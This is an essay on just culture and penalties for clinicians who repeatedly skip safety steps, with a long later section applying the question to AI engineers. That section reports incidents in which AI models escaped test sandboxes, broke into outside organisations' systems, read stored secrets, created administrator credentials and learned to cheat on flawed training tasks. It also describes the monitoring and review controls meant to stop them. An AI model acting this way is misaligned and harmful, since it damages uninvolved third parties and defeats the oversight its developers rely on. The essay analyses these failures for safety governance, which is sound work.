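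Recent philosophical work has moved further from individual blame. Van Baarle, Widdershoven and Molewijk argue in *Why ‘just culture’ needs philosophy* (2025) that many hospitals adopt restorative methods but still see an incident as one person's bad decision. They think this is a mistake because clinicians depend on one another in their work. In *Just culture as dialogical learning* (2025), they draw on care ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another, and dialogical hermeneutics, which treats understanding as something people reach through conversation. They conclude that those involved in an incident should work out together what happened and what each of them needs.

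Such a conversation could reveal a lot about the nurses who shared their passwords at the drug cabinet, because the whole unit had created the custom, but probably less about one surgeon who refuses what everyone else accepts. Van Baarle and colleagues say the process requires openness, mutual trust and an equal voice for everyone. An operating room where nurses are afraid to challenge the surgeon has none of these, so the hospital might have to restrain him before the conversation begins.

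### Parker and Davies's responsibility culture

Parker and Davies, in *No blame no gain*, try to keep individual responsibility while giving up most blame. They describe Dr. Jackson, who is on his third day on a busy, understaffed ward when he prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient without checking for allergies. He is responsible because he could have checked and should have known to. But blame, as they define it, also involves judging that he has serious flaws in his character or motives, which is unfair given the pressure he was under. His hospital should ask him to reflect on his part in the error and retrain if necessary, and should support him while he does.

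This weakens Reis-Dennis's claim that a hospital must either blame people or manage them. Asking Dr. Jackson to explain himself and make amends treats him as someone who can understand what he did, without requiring anyone to resent him. Parker and Davies borrow the idea from the philosopher Hanna Pickard. She developed it in clinical work with people who have addictions or personality disorders, where staff hold patients responsible for their behavior but remain compassionate.

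However, Parker and Davies offer a defense for most people who miss safety steps, but not much of one for the persistent violator. They write that blame would have been appropriate if Dr. Jackson had been under no pressure, or had known for certain about the allergy. The surgeon who refuses time-outs on quiet mornings, after several warnings, has no such excuse.

A responsibility culture also needs some response to people who won't take responsibility. Parker and Davies make a similar point against no-blame culture, asking what a hospital can do about a doctor who fails to report an error if nobody is ever to blame. The same difficulty arises if Dr. Jackson refuses to retrain, because his hospital must then either accept his refusal or impose something on him.

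### The hospital's share of responsibility

A persistent violator may share the fault with others. Jukola and Gadebusch Bondio argue that preventing infections is a collective moral responsibility of the hospital as an organization and the people who work there. They cite research linking outsourced cleaning to higher rates of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, in California and of MRSA in England. Outsourced cleaners in British Columbia told a researcher that they hesitated to report problems because they feared losing their jobs.

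Suppose a patient catches MRSA from a bed rail that a cleaner had no time to disinfect. The cleaner couldn't have prevented it, and perhaps no single manager chose the staffing that caused it. Jukola and Gadebusch Bondio say the hospital itself is then to blame, because it has a structure for making decisions and used it to save money. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm that people could have prevented.

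Jukola and Gadebusch Bondio state that a clinician who intentionally neglects hand hygiene, knowing that this endangers patients, is responsible whatever the hospital has done. But the hospital's conduct affects whether it is in a position to condemn her. If it has cut the cleaning budget and then suspends a nurse for putting patients at risk of infection, it is blaming her for something it does on a larger scale. She may still deserve the blame, but she can reasonably ask why no manager has lost pay too.

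Holding the whole team accountable raises a different problem. Neerukonda contrasts Wachter and Pronovost with the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, who told Harvard's medical graduates in 2011 that clinicians should work like pit crews. Gawande did not call for penalties. If a hospital penalized everyone in the room for a missed time-out, the nurse would have a strong reason to withhold the scalpel, and patients might be safer. But a nurse who had objected and been overruled would also lose pay, which she wouldn't deserve.

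### Judging what a colleague deserves

A hospital can't give people what they deserve unless it can judge their conduct reliably. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tested how far people agree on such judgments. In Spain, 449 health professionals, managers and community representatives, including journalists and members of patients' associations, watched comic-style videos of safety incidents and classified the behavior as honest error, at-risk behavior or reckless behavior. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time overall, and 67.4% of the time for reckless behavior.

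Random guessing among three categories would produce a match about a third of the time. The mismatches aren't necessarily mistakes, because the researchers settled their classification by consensus and didn't treat it as the truth. But if a third of judgments about reckless conduct differ from the rest, a clinician's punishment could depend on who sits on the panel. Lorenzo and colleagues also left out fatal outcomes to avoid distorting people's judgments, but a real panel may have to judge a colleague whose patient has died.

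Warnings should make it easier to judge whether a clinician deserves punishment, because a panel has to guess less about a surgeon who has skipped six time-outs since a written warning.

Reis-Dennis acknowledges that hospitals may be too corrupt or biased to punish people justly. He is more hopeful, but says he hasn't done the research needed to find out. He also thinks that the safest possible system would probably fail to treat people as persons, and that medicine should be prepared to face this.

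Given these doubts, desert is more useful as a limit on penalties than as a reason for them. A hospital that spares a guilty surgeon can still protect his patients by other means, such as letting nurses halt the operation, but suspending an innocent nurse wrongs her. A hospital should therefore penalize only people who deserve it, by no more than they deserve, and only when the penalty is likely to make patients safer. Under this rule the retired surgeon would get his bonus, which Reis-Dennis could fairly call an insult to everyone who held their time-outs. But withholding the bonus would protect nobody, and sending a message is a weak reason to penalize him when the hospital could criticize him openly instead.

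### Coercion and consent

Even a deserved penalty is coercive. It pressures a trained professional to follow a rule that she may sincerely reject.

This objection is strong when a rule replaces a doctor's judgment about treatment, as tight glucose control did. It is weaker for the surgical time-out, because surgeons have no special expertise in judging which patients don't need to be identified. Spending a few seconds on hand gel also hardly interferes with a doctor's judgment.

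The main reply is that the patient bears the risk and never agreed to it. Someone who consents to a knee operation accepts the dangers that remain when the team takes the usual precautions. Nobody asks her to accept the further danger of skipping the time-out so that the surgeon can start a minute sooner, and she is usually unconscious when he skips it. A surgeon could tell patients in advance that he doesn't hold time-outs, but few would then let him operate.

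*A just culture for both staff and patients* (Cunningham, Titcombe and Walsh, 2019) argues that organizations responding to serious harm must be as fair to patients as to staff, and that the discussion of just culture can seem one-sided to patients and families. Patients should be treated just as fairly before anyone has been harmed, when they have even less chance to speak for themselves.

The patient's lack of consent is a strong reason to stop the surgeon, but not automatically a reason to punish him. If a nurse can hold up the operation until the team has paused, she can protect the patient without anyone losing a week's pay. The reply therefore justifies penalties only where gentler measures have failed and a penalty would reduce the risk, since a suspension that leaves the risk unchanged does nothing for a patient who never consented to it.

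Penalties may also fall hardest on the people with the least power. According to Today's Hospitalist, Wachter and Pronovost were particularly concerned with willful offenders among physicians, who are at the top of the hierarchy. But auditors find nurses easier to watch, and hospitals have been readier to discipline them. The same penalty can also be a greater burden for a nurse, because a week without pay hurts a nurse without savings more than it hurts a surgeon.

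Selective punishment is especially awkward for Reis-Dennis's argument. If a hospital suspends a nurse and overlooks a surgeon who did the same thing, the nurse may get no more than she deserves. But everyone can see that the surgeon is above the rules, and punishment was supposed to correct that inequality. A hospital that isn't prepared to suspend its busiest surgeon would do better to suspend nobody for that offense.

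### What clinicians, patients and managers think

Wachter helped conduct a survey on whether people would accept penalties, published as *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices* (Driver, Katz and colleagues, 2014). Of the 287 people connected with the University of California, San Francisco, who received the questionnaire, 183 completed it: 22 senior physicians, 33 residents, 61 nurses, 47 medical students and 20 hospital inpatients. The questionnaire described a clinician who failed to clean their hands, to assess a patient's risk of falling or to conduct a time-out properly. Respondents said how many such failures, if any, would make each of several responses appropriate.

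All the groups approved of feedback, but support for penalties (a fine, suspension without pay or dismissal) depended on the rule. Compared with hand hygiene, the odds that a respondent would ever favor a penalty were 4.29 times as high for the time-out and 1.74 times as high for the fall assessment. If half of a group supported penalties for hand hygiene, for example, a ratio of 4.29 would mean that about 81% supported them for the time-out.

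Patients and senior physicians supported penalties to a similar extent, though with so few of each, the survey could have missed a large difference. The other groups were much less supportive:

| Group | Odds of ever favoring a penalty, compared with patients |
|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 0.88 |
| Nurses | 0.17 |
| Medical students | 0.12 |
| Residents | 0.09 |

Patients also favored penalties after fewer failures than nurses, students and residents did. A fifth of patients would have penalized a clinician after one missed hand cleaning, and four-fifths would have done so by 11 to 15 misses. Many doctors miss that many in a morning. Patients who knew this might have chosen a higher number, or they might have been shocked that doctors miss so often.

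Nurses opposed penalties even though they were the group most likely to rate the potential harm of missing a time-out as high (86%). They may have expected hospitals to penalize them in particular, but the survey included no question about this. The senior physicians and residents all came from internal medicine, so the penalties they endorsed for missed time-outs would mostly fall on surgeons.

Respondents supported penalties more than they supported posting a clinician's failures on a public website, which only 34% thought was ever appropriate for hand hygiene. Driver and colleagues counted someone as favoring penalties if they accepted any of three, while public reporting was a single option. The difference in support therefore may not count against Reis-Dennis, even though public exposure expresses blame more openly than a fine does.

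The survey measured attitudes, and majority support for a punishment doesn't make it deserved. It also doesn't show that respondents were thinking about what clinicians deserved, since someone might call a suspension "appropriate" because she thought the clinician had earned it or because she thought it would work. Respondents who judged a failure more dangerous were more willing to penalize it, which fits either explanation. The results are still useful to a hospital that wants its staff to see a policy as legitimate, and they suggest that nurses and trainees would be the hardest to persuade.

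The Sydney managers whom McInnes and colleagues interviewed were divided on the moral question as well as the practical one. Some compared a patient who catches an infection because of poor hand hygiene with one who receives the wrong drug, and thought repeat offenders were unsafe to practice. A number wanted hospitals to report them to health professionals' registration boards. Others doubted that staff were consciously refusing to clean their hands, or worried that a punitive approach would damage a positive culture. One pointed out that the hospital was already short of doctors and nurses.

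Several managers said junior staff would be afraid to challenge their seniors. Those who favored penalties wanted the state health ministry to consult hospitals when designing them and to define noncompliance clearly. All 13 would have been more likely to impose such penalties than to receive them, and McInnes and colleagues didn't interview the junior doctors and nurses who might have disagreed.

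## AI engineers who routinely skip safety procedures

Little in Wachter and Pronovost's argument is specific to medicine. It could apply wherever a trained person keeps skipping an easy, worthwhile precaution and other people bear the risk. An AI engineer might fit that description if she keeps changing a chatbot without the required review, or keeps running hazardous tests without checking that they are sealed off from the internet.

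AI developers have published accounts of several safety failures since 2025. The accounts discussed here mostly describe what the company will change and barely address whether it should discipline anyone. None describes an engineer who kept breaking a safety rule after a warning, so applying the argument for sanctions to AI takes a lot of extrapolation.

### What the procedures are

Four procedures matter most:

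- Before a release, staff evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for harmful behavior.
- When someone wants to change a model already in use, a colleague reviews the change first. It may be an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it sees a user's message.
- Someone with the authority to do so looks at the test results and approves the deployment, or refuses.
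- Engineers run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should give the model no route to the internet.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes secure testing in the most detail. Anthropic asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the test is solvable, state in the prompt what is off limits, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model strays.

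Like a surgical time-out, verifying the sandbox guards against a mistake that an engineer may never have seen.

### Cases from xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began telling users about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they asked. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI wrote that the change was unauthorized, broke its internal policies and "circumvented" its code review process for prompt changes.

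On xAI's account this was a violation, since people rarely circumvent a review by accident. It doesn't look like a workaround, because directing a chatbot to give a particular political answer is unlikely to be urgent work that a slow review was delaying. It counts as a single violation because there is no sign of an earlier warning. xAI did not explain who made the change, why, or how they got past the review. Gizmodo noted that xAI strongly implied an insider was responsible without plainly calling that person an employee. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI didn't disclose what happened to the people involved.

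Three months earlier, an xAI employee had edited Grok's prompt so that it ignored sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that a cofounder said the employee had come from OpenAI, had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture," and had expected the change to help but hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. Making a well-meant change without confirmation sounds like at-risk behavior.

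No public evidence links the two prompt changes to one person, but together they count against xAI. After the first, the cofounder said the system was working as it should, because users had spotted the edit and xAI had reversed it, but three months later someone could still change the prompt without a review.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt said Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the outside company providing the test environment knew about. Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. In one exercise, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic found these incidents in July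 2026 when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth incident, from January.

The misconfiguration was an error, since people can't deliberately ignore an open connection they don't know about. Anthropic accepted that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Omitting these precautions would have been a violation only if a rule required them. Anthropic later wrote that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration, which suggests that no such rule existed. It has not disclosed whether anyone proposed the precautions earlier and was overruled.

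In July 2026 Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure. In September it revised part of that diagnosis, concluding that the models had shown "recklessness" and had been biased in judging whether the internet they reached was real. This finding is about the models and has no bearing on whether an engineer consciously disregarded a risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27. Staff on call traced it to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop. The staff appear to have made what Reason calls a mistake, because they investigated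 and reached the wrong conclusion. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "the benefit of hindsight" when it criticized its early response, and anyone judging those staff now has it too.

The closest thing to a routine omission happened in Anthropic's training process. Models learn partly by attempting practice tasks, and a badly built task can reward them for cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect tasks, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. The reviewers may have made honest mistakes, or they may have gradually stopped checking flags carefully. Anthropic has not reported how many flags they dismissed, or whether a few people made most of the dismissals.

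| Case | Likely classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | At-risk behavior | An earlier warning to the same employee |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Single violation | Earlier unreviewed changes by the same person, or proof that the review was unworkable |
| Claude's tests connected to the internet | Error | A required check that somebody knowingly skipped |
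| OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026 | Error | A rule that obliged staff to stop the test |
| Dismissed flags at Anthropic | Error or drift | Reviewers who kept dismissing flags unread after a warning |

None of these is a known case of persistent violation. This is only weak evidence that persistent violators are rare, because companies publish accounts of incidents but keep their disciplinary records private.

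### Applying the six conditions

Wachter's conditions for holding individuals to account suit some of these procedures much better than others.

Importance is the easiest condition to meet. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. California lawmakers are concerned about worse harms, and define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nothing in the cases above came close to that, so the argument for sanctions in AI depends more on forecasts than the argument for sanctions over hand hygiene does. A company would also have to choose which procedures to enforce this way, because skipping a review that catches clumsy wording in a chatbot's greeting isn't serious enough to justify a suspension.

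The evidence that the procedures reduce harm is uneven, and it is strongest for isolating tests. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been cut off as intended, since a model can't attack a company it can't reach. But isolation can fail. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

The evidence for pre-release evaluations is weaker. Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal that its models would misbehave this badly, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Evaluations may well catch other dangers, but a company that dismissed an engineer for skipping an evaluation would struggle to show what the evaluation would have found.

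In an experiment relevant to reviewing practice tasks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that training on many flawed tasks does damage, but not how much harm follows when a reviewer lets one or two through. Hospitals have a similar problem in deciding how far hand hygiene compliance must rise to prevent infections.

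The rules also change quickly. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. This was false, and Anthropic thought it might have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. By the end of August 2026, the company was advising testers to give an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet." If it had been penalizing engineers who departed from the old wording, it would have been enforcing a practice it was about to abandon, much like a hospital that suspended doctors for not practicing tight glucose control.

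The cofounder attributed the February change to a new employee who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's rules. If that is right, xAI hadn't finished training the employee. Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to its current list of practices only after the July disclosures, so a tester who skipped one of the steps before then might not have known that anyone expected it.

Compliance was not always easy. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. A reviewer who approved tasks without checking them properly in March could plead overload, but that excuse is weaker after the rebuild. AI has also added to reviewers' workload by writing code faster than people can check it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that code review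 had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which responded by giving some of the work to a team of Claude instances.

Software companies can make a safety step impossible to skip, which hospitals mostly cannot. A company can block any prompt change until a second person approves it, and xAI promised measures of this kind after the May incident. Tired or forgetful engineers then can't omit the review. Anyone who gets around it has probably done so on purpose, so it is much easier to show that an engineer chose to break the rule than that a clinician chose to skip a hand cleaning. The company would still need an emergency route, with a review afterwards, for an engineer who has to stop a chatbot from doing harm at three in the morning.

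Whether expectations are clear depends on how a company writes the rule. "A colleague must approve every prompt change" leaves little room for interpretation, but an instruction to stop a test when an agent's behavior looks suspicious relies on the engineer's judgment. An on-call engineer who judges badly hasn't broken a rule. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, so reviewers presumably had wide discretion before, and it would be unfair to apply the new criteria to their old decisions.

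### Auditing engineers from logs

A fair audit, the last of the six conditions, looks much easier for engineers than for clinicians. Hospital auditors see only a tiny share of hand cleanings, but a software company can record every prompt change, including when it was made and from which account.

The records also include the total number of flags each reviewer handled, so the company can calculate error rates without posting an observer. Hospitals struggle to collect the equivalent totals. If two reviewers each wrongly dismiss 20 flags, but one handled 400 and the other 40, their error rates are 5% and 50%. The company should still check whether the second reviewer was assigned the hardest cases before drawing any conclusion about her.

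An incident can go unnoticed even when it is recorded. Anthropic had a transcript of the January 2026 break-in for about seven months before anyone noticed. Its first search, in July, missed it. After finding it in August, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious.

Logs can also implicate the wrong person, because an entry identifies only an account, and an AI agent may have been controlling it. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, and that another model created a new administrator credential for itself. Before a company accuses an engineer based on a log, it needs other evidence that she, and not an agent, took the action.

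A recorded approval does not prove that anyone looked at the change. A reviewer who approves a thousand lines in ten seconds has almost certainly not read them, but one who leaves the page open for ten minutes may not have read them either. A company that penalized missing approvals would probably get more box-ticking, as a hospital might if it penalized missing surgical time-outs.

### Duties on firms, executives and engineers

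California places its main duties on companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model and how it ensures that staff follow the framework's procedures. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

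These duties apply to the company, but an engineer who skips a step in the framework could put it in breach. That gives the company a reason to discipline her, much as Medicare's penalties led hospitals to pressure their own staff. The company also has a reason to promise less, since it writes the framework itself.

Enforcement so far has also targeted companies. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released a coding model (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. After the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI.

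The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, sets out who within a company should be responsible for the risks from its models. A board committee should oversee these risks. Executives who run research or products should be responsible for managing them, and should delegate parts of the job to operational managers. A different executive, with no stake in research or products, should monitor the process. The code's provisions on responsibility set no personal penalties for people in these roles, but they would make it easier to establish which executive was in charge if an engineer skipped a check because the schedule left no time for it.

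Companies can presumably dismiss employees for breaking their rules, but their public statements tend to avoid blaming individuals. Anthropic described its response to the July incidents as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture." In an unrelated incident in March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The tool's creator wrote that "it's never an individual's fault," according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Lean Blog (2026) reports that nobody was fired.

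The leniency was reasonable if the leak was the packaging error that Anthropic described. An outsider told Fortune (2026) that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. But "never" is too broad. Taken literally, it would excuse whoever circumvented xAI's review, and it amounts to the blanket amnesty that Reason rejected.

### Whether to penalize individuals

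The scale of the possible harm favors penalties. An engineer who edits a system prompt changes the chatbot for everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor who skips the hand gel endangers the next patient. The people at risk have also consented to even less than a surgeon's patient, who at least agreed to an operation. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package did not know that a test was under way.

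Deterrence is more plausible here than for hand hygiene. If a company can detect nearly every unreviewed change, it may rarely have to impose a penalty, as with flu vaccination. None of the accounts above includes a developer's comparison of compliance with and without penalties, so this remains a prediction.

Professional standards are a further argument, but a less developed one. AI engineers generally don't need a license, whereas doctors and airline pilots need one that a body other than their employer can revoke. If a developer dismisses an engineer for repeatedly bypassing safety reviews, a competitor may hire the engineer, who may do the same there. A developer may prefer to overlook such conduct by a star researcher, as hospitals have done with busy surgeons, because it knows that rivals would hire her.

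The lack of a licensing body also makes penalties less fair. The engineer's employer writes the rule, investigates the breach and decides the punishment, and it may find it easier to blame her than its own deadlines. xAI's public remarks about a recent hire from OpenAI show how easily a company's explanation can turn into blaming an employee. A licensing body could offer an independent hearing, but it would need stable standards to enforce. It could start with a few that are unlikely to change, such as bans on falsifying test results and disabling a required review. Detailed rules for wording prompts would soon be out of date.

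The objection about deadlines is stronger. Engineers don't decide how many practice tasks the company produces or when a model must ship. Anthropic's managers could freeze changes for a month and move roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, which no reviewer could have done, however careful. If an engineer skips a sandbox check because her manager told her to start the test at once, it makes more sense to penalize the manager. Her defense is weaker if her colleagues do the check and still meet the same deadline.

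Penalties could also make a company less likely to learn about mistakes. An engineer who realizes she left last week's sandbox open is best placed to report it, but if she expects to lose her job, she may close the connection without telling anyone. Because it has transcripts, the company depends less on her honesty than a hospital does on that of a nurse who gave the wrong drug, but Anthropic's first search shows that it still needs her to be honest. Staff also notice things that automated systems miss or flag late. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board about a month before the June alert.

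Whistleblower rules would not much help an engineer who reports her own omission. California's law protects certain employees who disclose that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, but according to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors from that protection. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about serious risks. Neither provides for leniency toward people who report their own omissions.

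A developer could adopt the FAA's leniency toward pilots who report their own inadvertent violations, and keep penalties for deliberate breaches that its own audits uncover. An engineer who forgot to check the sandbox could then report the mistake without being penalized, but that protection would not cover a colleague who had disabled the check after two warnings.
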